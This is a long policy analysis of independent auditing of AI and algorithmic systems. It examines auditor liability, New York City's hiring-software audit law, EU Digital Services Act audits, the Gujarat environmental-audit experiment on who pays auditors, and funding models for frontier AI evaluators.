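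Fathom originally supported a stronger protection called a safe harbor. SB 813, a California bill described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), would have protected certified companies from some liability. The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom expected the type of legal protection to change. California enacted a version of the bill in September 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares that version with other American laws and bills. It mentions immunity only for the federal draft and evidentiary support only for Connecticut.

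### Would liability make AI audits better?

The argument for liability is that auditors take more care if they pay for their mistakes. Suppose an extra check would cost $100,000 and reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The check is worth $1 million to society on average. But if the auditor's liability can't exceed its $500,000 fee, the check saves the auditor only $500 in expected damages, so the auditor has little financial reason to do the check.

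Unlimited liability doesn't completely solve this problem. An auditor with only $20 million in assets and insurance can't lose more than that, so the check saves it an expected $20,000, which is still less than the check costs. Immunity for catastrophic losses therefore removes less deterrence than it appears to for a small nonprofit. It removes much more for a large accounting firm or consultancy that could pay the damages.

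Liability can also make audits less useful. Auditors can protect themselves by agreeing to test less, refusing to give an opinion or raising their fees, and some may leave the market. The remaining reports might be accurate but too narrow to be useful. Immunity makes it easier for auditors to take on broad questions about dangerous systems, especially while testing methods are immature. Even a careful auditor could miss a hidden ability, and a court might later treat the failure as obvious.

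A safe harbor for companies encourages them to seek audits, but if every approved certificate brings the same legal protection, they have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Connecticut can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was checking for because of a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. That could deter lenient IVOs, provided the state investigates.

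NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) suggests that independent evaluation may require exposing some evaluators, perhaps auditors, to liability and protecting others, perhaps researchers, from it. This distinction is sensible because an auditor who signs a favorable opinion has invited people to rely on it, while a researcher who publishes a flaw without charging the company hasn't sold anyone assurance.

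A reasonable compromise would excuse auditors' honest mistakes in difficult tests but not recklessness, such as ignoring clear warning signs. The federal draft excuses both. Legislators could also require auditors to carry insurance, as the EU did for notified bodies unless the state covered their liability. Insurers would then have a reason to examine an auditor's methods before offering cover. For disasters too large to insure, the threat of losing a license may deter a small auditor more than a judgment it couldn't pay.

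## What did the first legally required audits of algorithms show?

Lawmakers drafting rules for AI auditors can look at two existing laws that require companies to have their algorithms audited. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Its auditors calculate some ratios and need not give a verdict. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audits in 2024. Auditors under that law must give a verdict, but they can leave out questions that matter a great deal to users.

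### New York requires a number but sets no pass mark

The New York law applies to programs that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort candidates. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to cases where the employer relies on the program alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. In those cases, the employer must have an independent auditor examine the program every year.

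The rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on the issues in the audit. An auditor isn't independent if they have helped to use, develop or distribute the program. They also can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule doesn't mention training or experience, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that auditors don't need the city's approval.

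The auditor calculates impact ratios for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the program selects 200 of the men (40%) and 120 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold that American guidelines use as a rule of thumb. Selecting eight more women would have raised it to 0.8.

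With this many applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 times if the program treated men and women alike. But if it had selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, and chance alone would produce such a gap about a third of the time. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, but it requires the employer to publish the number of applicants in each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can do this calculation.

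The employer must also publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the selection rates and ratios, the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and the date it began using the program. It can then keep using the program whatever the ratios are. One of the city's sample audits, of a program that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. DCWP states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other laws against discrimination still apply.

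This makes a Local Law 144 audit an evidence-only engagement by statute. It resembles agreed-upon procedures, but the auditor has more freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave it to the auditor, or to some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also limit the data to certain years or regions if the audit summary discloses this.

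For programs that give scores instead of selecting people, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

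### Few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They looked for an audit report and for the notice that employers must give candidates about the software. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

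Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

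The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of these employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that its software doesn't carry enough weight in hiring for the law to apply. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Two employers could use the same program in slightly different ways, and only one of them would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this **null compliance**: an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt from it.

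Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. That might protect applicants from a biased program, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced it were fairer.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, perhaps most, of the programs on the market would fall below 0.8, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, but they couldn't establish why.

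Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or a maximum of $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.75 would help the people bringing it. A difference in willingness to publish can badly distort the public record. If 50 employers have good ratios and 50 have bad ones, and ten with good ratios publish but only one with a bad ratio does, ten of the 11 published results will be good.

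### The published audits had serious gaps

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found worse results. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

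This finding can be consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because one study counted individual ratios and the other counted audits with at least one failure. An audit can report 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in the same audits, which would reduce that figure, and the second study covered many more audits. Still, "98% of ratios passed" and "half of audits had a failure" can both describe much the same market, and a vendor will naturally prefer the first description.

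Missing data cast doubt on both figures. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the ratios by supposing that every missing applicant belonged to one group. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n*, and another *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

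In the example above, the program selected 120 of 400 women. Suppose 100 more applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the program rejected every one, it selected 120 of 500 women, or 24%. If they were all women and it selected every one, it selected 220 of 500, or 44%. With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10, so the reported 0.75 is much less informative than it seems.

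By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. This figure is more believable but still large for audits that many readers will take as reassurance.

Some audits contained little real evidence. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In a large enough sample, random scores will usually show little bias regardless of how the program treats people. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

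Some audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer whose website they were on. For example, JetBlue and the bank Citizens posted audits of HireVue's tools that appeared to share some results. The rules allow pooling, so this isn't necessarily improper.

Auditors also made mistakes with the basic formula. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the denominator is always the rate for the most selected group. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the program, which the law requires the employer to publish.

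### Auditors worked out the rules for themselves

Interviews with auditors help explain these results. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews may not cover the worst or best practices.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice and thought an auditor should not. Others saw no conflict between auditing and advising. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor, which appears to conflict with a rule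 that bars anyone who works for the employer from serving as the auditor.

Getting data was often harder than analyzing it. The law regulates employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and the law doesn't require them to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients didn't record sex or race and argued that their software therefore couldn't be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said auditors often inferred them from applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

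An auditor could mislead readers with real data by choosing which rows to include. One interviewee said they would never do this, but that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A reader who sees only the final table can't tell whether the rows were chosen this way.

Many of these faults come from the rules rather than from dishonest auditors. The city left key choices open, didn't require vendors to cooperate, and didn't check whether auditors were competent. A stricter definition of independence would help with the in-house audits but wouldn't produce the missing data.

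### The city missed most of the problems

DCWP, which enforces the law, relied largely on complaints. This was bound to make enforcement difficult, because applicants have no reason to complain about a program if they were never told it was used to reject them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The staff also re-examined 32 published audits in which DCWP had found one problem, and they found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

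The Comptroller's review of DCWP was also a third-party audit, and it shows what an auditor can do with suitable criteria and the power to look inside an organization. The Comptroller could compare DCWP's work with the law and DCWP's own procedures, but the hiring-software auditors had no such standard for the software.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write procedures, and, where appropriate, interview companies and watch demonstrations of their software. These changes should catch more incomplete reports, but they don't alter what auditors must do under the law. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned consumer-protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral prices, but no change to the hiring-software rules in the same chapter. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026*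 (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may eventually supply some of the missing facts.

The law around the audits has changed more than the audits have. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. New York State, by contrast, wrote such claims explicitly into its human-rights statute, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than when the audit law took effect, but can still expect legal trouble in New York if it publishes the result.

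### European auditors have to reach a verdict

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an annual audit of every platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company pays for the audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, requires the auditor to aim for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use.

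The auditor can give one of three opinions. According to a European Commission summary, "positive" means the company complies, "positive with comments" means it complies but the auditor has remarks or suggestions, and "negative" means it doesn't comply. The middle opinion resembles an accountant's qualified opinion but is more favorable, because accountants qualify an opinion when they have found something materially wrong or couldn't get enough evidence on some point.

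Article 37 is also much stricter than New York about independence:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Other services to the company | No specific ban, but the auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the program | No non-audit services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Rotation | No limit | No more than ten consecutive years |
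| Fees | No specific rule on fees that depend on the result | The fee can't depend on the result |
| Expertise | No specific requirement | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence |
| After a bad result | The employer publishes it | The auditor makes recommendations, and the company must adopt them or explain why not |

These rules have gaps too. The ban on other services covers only services related to the audited matters, so an accounting firm could sell unrelated tax advice to a platform it audits. The ten-year limit won't force any auditor out until the 2030s. Under both laws, the audited company or its vendor can choose the auditor.

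The published opinions are most informative about duties that an auditor can check against documents. EY audited Google Play and gave reasonable assurance on most of its duties, but gave no opinion on the store's algorithms.

EY could have given a better reason than the risk of bias, namely that nobody had told it how much bias would be too much. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children, but sets no figure for an acceptable risk. An auditor can check that a platform wrote a risk assessment, consulted the right people and adopted some safeguards. Judging whether a recommendation system still does too much harm is far harder, and an auditor who tried would be making policy.

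Audit opinions also depend on the benchmark. For example, Google Play passed the requirement to let users communicate "rapidly" under Google's own benchmark, which did not include how long users wait for a reply.

This makes it difficult to judge auditors by what regulators find later. The European Commission can take audit results into account, but it interprets the law itself. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. Auditors have to examine the same kinds of duty, but they could get all their facts right and still reach a different conclusion. For example, an auditor might accept an advertising archive because it exists and contains the fields on the platform's list, while the Commission objects that researchers can't use it. A fair comparison would need to match the duty, the period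 and the benchmark. It would show an auditor's error only if the auditor had missed evidence or accepted a benchmark that clearly conflicted with the law.

### Is a number or a judgment more useful?

Applying each law to the other's subject makes the difference between them clearer. A European-style auditor would have to give the hiring program with an impact ratio of 0.75 a negative opinion and recommend changes if the auditor's benchmark were "no ratio below 0.8", but could give it a positive opinion if the benchmark were "the employer reviews its ratios every quarter". A New York-style auditor of an app store might report that the typical user waits nine days for a reply and leave readers to decide whether that is rapid.

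There is a good case for New York's approach of publishing ratios without setting a pass mark. Anyone can recalculate a ratio, combine it with others and argue about what it means. Gerchick and colleagues found impossible ratios and missing applicants because the reports contained tables. Such errors would have been much harder to find in a page that said only "compliant". If the pass mark were 0.8, vendors might adjust their programs until they reached 0.81, or drop unfavorable data. Employment lawyers and researchers have also long disputed whether 0.8 is the right line. Wright and colleagues, among the law's sharper critics, think it has at least made some companies measure their software and ask whether they need it.

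But this defense assumes that people see the numbers and can act on them. The students often couldn't find the reports. Those who found them learned nothing about the human recruiters they might face instead, who could easily be more biased than the software. A job applicant who reads that a ratio is 0.75 can ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

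The European approach is better suited to readers who can't do the analysis themselves. Many of a platform's duties, such as giving users a fair way to appeal, can't be measured with one number, so somebody has to weigh the evidence. A negative opinion also requires the company to respond in writing. Even the long exclusions have some merit, because an auditor who can't support an opinion on an algorithm shouldn't give one, and a wrong positive opinion would be worse than a visible gap.

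The gaps fall where users most need help. A platform can publish its terms of service and complaint statistics for anyone to read, but outsiders can't examine its ranking algorithm. If the auditor leaves the algorithm out, users have no other independent check on it.

On this evidence, the European law has better rules for auditors, while New York has the better rule for what they publish. A law could combine the two by requiring an auditor to give an opinion against benchmarks that the company didn't write, and to publish the figures behind it, including how many cases were missing. If the auditor refused to give an opinion on some question, outsiders could still examine the figures.

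Null compliance comes from letting companies decide privately whether the law applies to them, so a better metric or a better audit opinion would not solve it. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer says it gives to the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a public register of audits in a standard format. The city could go further and require every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and, if it has no audit, why not. DCWP could then investigate false statements, whereas it has almost nothing to investigate when an employer simply posts no audit.

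## Does payment by the audited company bias the findings, and what could replace it?

Under both the New York and the EU law, the company being audited, or its vendor, can choose and pay the auditor. Financial audits work the same way. Critics of this **auditee-pays model** say that auditors will go easy on whoever pays them, while defenders reply that an auditor known for leniency would soon lose the credibility that clients pay for. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the criticism on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and found it largely right. But they changed more than who paid the auditors, so their results don't show that changing the payer alone would fix AI audits.

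### How a client can influence an honest auditor

A company can get a favorable report without bribing anyone, by reading auditors' earlier work and hiring the one whose methods are most lenient toward products like its own. Suppose five honest auditors would report different failure rates for the same chatbot because they score borderline answers differently, and their rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A company that picked an auditor at random would expect a reported rate of 2%. If it could identify the most lenient of the five in advance, it would expect about 1.4%, because the lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A stricter code of ethics wouldn't help, because none of these auditors has broken any rule.

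The client also decides whether to hire the same auditor next year. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI companies' freedom to choose their evaluators with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This could distort the ratings even if no agency lied, because strict agencies lost work to lenient ones, which then rated more of the securities that later collapsed.

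Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they want to. If so, the bias would be unconscious, and changing auditors' incentives might achieve little. The Gujarat results give some reason to hope that changing incentives can still help.

### When does reputation keep auditors honest?

Whether the defenders' argument holds depends on how many clients the auditor has and how likely a false report is to be exposed. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally profitable clients and loses one if it issues an honest but unfavorable report. A false favorable report keeps that client, but the auditor loses all *n* if anyone exposes it. The false report is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*, which is 1% for an auditor with 100 clients and 25% for one with four.

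Auditors also have consciences, and some have licenses to lose, so most will be more honest than the calculation implies. But it still suggests that reputation is a poor safeguard in frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. A specialist evaluator that lived on their fees would be much like the auditor with four clients. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients, but the partner in charge of one account may depend heavily on it. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the failure of the energy company Enron, which had paid it $52 million in 2000.

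Compliance platforms that recommend auditors to their customers could make the problem worse. If an audit firm's 100 clients all come through one platform, the firm in effect has a single client. A few unfavorable reports might persuade the platform to send the next 100 customers elsewhere, even if none of the existing customers complained.

The effect of an auditor's reputation also depends on who knows about it. A bank that relies on an audit when lending wants a strict auditor, but the company that hires the auditor may want a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues point out that when factories choose their own auditors, an audit firm can win business by becoming known for leniency. The same could happen in AI auditing if vendors know the auditors' reputations but the vendors' customers don't.

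Finally, someone has to be able to detect a dishonest audit finding. False accounts often come to light when a company runs out of cash. But a chatbot that fails once in a million requests might never embarrass the auditor who passed it, and if it did, the auditor could plausibly blame bad luck.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, whereas the EU's platform law allows ten. The regulator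 could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

Some auditors charged too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about $480, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, would have cost about $800.

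The researchers studied all 473 plants that were eligible for this kind of audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
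- Staff from independent engineering colleges visited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter received $700.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

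For particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

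Across eight pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as legal 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. Under the reformed system, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some misreporting continued at the reformed plants, where auditors reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, which makes it possible to tell whether the reform changed auditors' behavior or just attracted better auditors. The same firms reported readings within the legal limit about 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants than at plants that had chosen them. This is the most useful result for anyone designing AI audits, because it shows that the same auditors can produce reliable or unreliable reports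 depending on the terms of the job. It also counts against the idea that auditors can't help being biased.

The researchers also measured emissions in both groups about six months after the last audit visits, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reformed audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their most extreme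 readings are capped, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform mattered, because every reformed plant received the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. The timing suggests that the bonuses had an effect, since the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonuses began. There is weaker evidence that backchecks mattered by themselves. Auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those too.

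Some of the improvement probably came from checking the auditors' work and rewarding accuracy, not just from cutting their financial tie to the plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform also depended on one another. If a central fund had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, the plants could have kept choosing lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors without raising the fee, the auditors might still have skipped the measurements. And if they had raised the fee without backchecks, auditors could have collected it and also accepted a payment from the plant.

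Proposals for AI audits tend to focus on who pays the auditor. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that they should give at least as much attention to whether anyone repeats the auditor's tests.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and there are two reasons to be careful about applying them to AI. First, some AI audit findings are harder to verify. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, and a second tester can repeat a set of harmful prompts or recalculate a hiring program's impact ratios. But two experts who disagree about whether a company's safety case is convincing may both have done their work properly. Second, Gujarat's regulator could impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants in the sample lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. An AI company that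 expects no consequences from a bad report has less reason to improve, even if the auditor is honest.

### Evidence from credit ratings and accounting

Credit ratings offer a closer test of payment alone, because one agency changed who paid it while a competitor did not. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the bonds' issuers. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

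The payment models were not randomly assigned, and an issuer that pays might also share more information, which could justify a better rating. But that doesn't easily explain why ratings increased more where the agency had more money at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that also suggest business interests affect ratings. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

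The evidence on accountants is more mixed. Researchers have mainly asked whether an audit firm becomes more lenient when it also sells the client other services, such as tax advice or consulting. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the business may not survive. They found no significant link between fees for other services and the auditor's willingness to give the warning. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that a company adjusted its accounts to reach the target. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to have to correct their accounts later, perhaps because the auditor had come to know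 the business better.

Every company in these studies chose and paid its own auditor, so the studies test whether extra fees do additional harm and can't show that the auditee-pays model itself is harmless. The companies also decided how much advice to buy, so those with high fees may have differed in other ways.

An AI auditor that also sells advice may have to judge its own advice, which is a stronger reason to restrict other services than these statistics are. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This seems right where there are enough firms. A small vendor that needs both services could hire two firms, as companies already do for financial auditing and consulting.

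### Would AI auditors behave the same way?

The published hiring-software audits can't show whether payment by the audited company biases the findings, because New York's law doesn't provide for centrally assigned auditors whose results could be compared. The audits do suggest that New York's auditors aren't simply selling clean results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in more than half of the audits they collected.

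But a New York employer can avoid bad publicity more easily by not posting an audit it dislikes than by pressuring the auditor. Some auditors told researchers that their clients had withheld audits in this way. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit a report risked closure, so a plant that wanted to appear compliant needed a favorable report. If New York prevented employers from withholding audits, for example with the public register that several researchers want, the pressure on auditors would probably increase. A publication rule therefore also needs some check on the auditors.

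A small program of backchecks would reveal a problem on the scale of Gujarat's. Suppose the city had paid a second auditor to repeat 23 of the 116 audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, or 20%, from the original records. If 29% of audits reported a false pass, the chance of finding none among the 23 would be 0.71²³, or about 1 in 2,600. If 10% did, the chance would be about 9%. The main obstacle would be getting the records, because the law doesn't require vendors to hand them over.

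Frontier AI has too few developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Two evaluators could still examine the same model, one chosen by the developer and one by somebody else, with neither seeing the other's work until both had finished. If their findings differed consistently over a dozen models, that would suggest that who chooses the evaluator affects the findings. A difference in the access and time each received would also be informative, since a developer that can't choose its evaluator might make the evaluator's job harder instead.

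As a cheaper step, Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results. These reviews would be worth doing under any payment model, but the reviewers would have to be able to repeat tests. Reading the reports alone would not have exposed Gujarat's auditors, because their invented numbers looked reasonable.

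### Payment in computing credits

Several evaluators of frontier models avoid the auditee-pays problem by refusing the companies' money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit where Brundage works, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit of the company, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work" (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

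METR and AVERI both accept free use of AI companies' models. METR acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", and AVERI takes credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

These credits can be worth a lot. In a post of 14 October 2026 on assessing whether models are aligned, METR put six days of investigation at about $400,000 in credits, and a rigorous two-month investigation at more than $10 million. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that a whole audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but it would pay for at most seven of the two-month investigations if METR had to buy everything at those prices.

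There is a good argument that giving an evaluator free credits for testing doesn't create much of a conflict of interest. The evaluator can't spend them on salaries or offices, and the company is doing something similar to a manufacturer that gives a laboratory free samples. The credits also cost the company less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity. Paying full price would be a questionable way for an evaluator to become independent, because it would be sending money to the company it was investigating.

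The argument is weaker when evaluators use the credits for more than the audit. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them could slow much of its other work. Its staff could be aware of this even if no company threatened to withdraw them.

Credits also give the company some control over what an audit can find. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed that a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens, so a company could make its model look safer by giving the evaluator fewer credits. This would affect the result more directly than the evaluator's gratitude would, and readers couldn't detect it if the evaluator disclosed only that it had received free credits.

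Dependence on access can bias an evaluator in the same way as payment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR had no power to make them do so again. An evaluator that relies on invitations can lose future work even if the companies don't pay it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate, which is sensible but doesn't address dependence on access.

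It would be better if the company committed the credits before testing started, with no right to withdraw them, and let the evaluator decide how to use them. The evaluator could then report how many credits it requested, how many it received and whether it ran out. A law requiring audits could also require a computing budget for them. Evaluators could keep separate accounts for their other research and buy the tokens for it with donors' money, at least where the amounts are small enough.

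### Who else could choose and pay the auditor?

In the auditee-pays model, the audited company both chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Most alternatives separate these roles. A company can pay for an audit without much harm if it has no say in who conducts it and can't reduce the payment afterward.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pooled fund | An independent administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | Needs new laws and institutions |
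| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator, or the company at the regulator's direction | The company | Often starts only after something looks wrong |
| Insurance | The insurer | The company, through premiums | Ignores losses the policy doesn't cover |
| Trust | Trustees | The company, in advance | The company decides whether to refill it |
| Philanthropy | Donors and the evaluator | Donors | Can't compel access, and follows donors' priorities |
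| Public funding | A government body | Taxpayers | Depends on politics and public-sector pay |

Kalkar and colleagues favor a **mandatory pooled fund**. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance, scaled to how much evaluation their systems needed. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which organizations were qualified to verify AI systems. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, choose a verifier for each job and pay it. Neither the companies nor the verifiers would help govern the administrator. A company could object to a verifier because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

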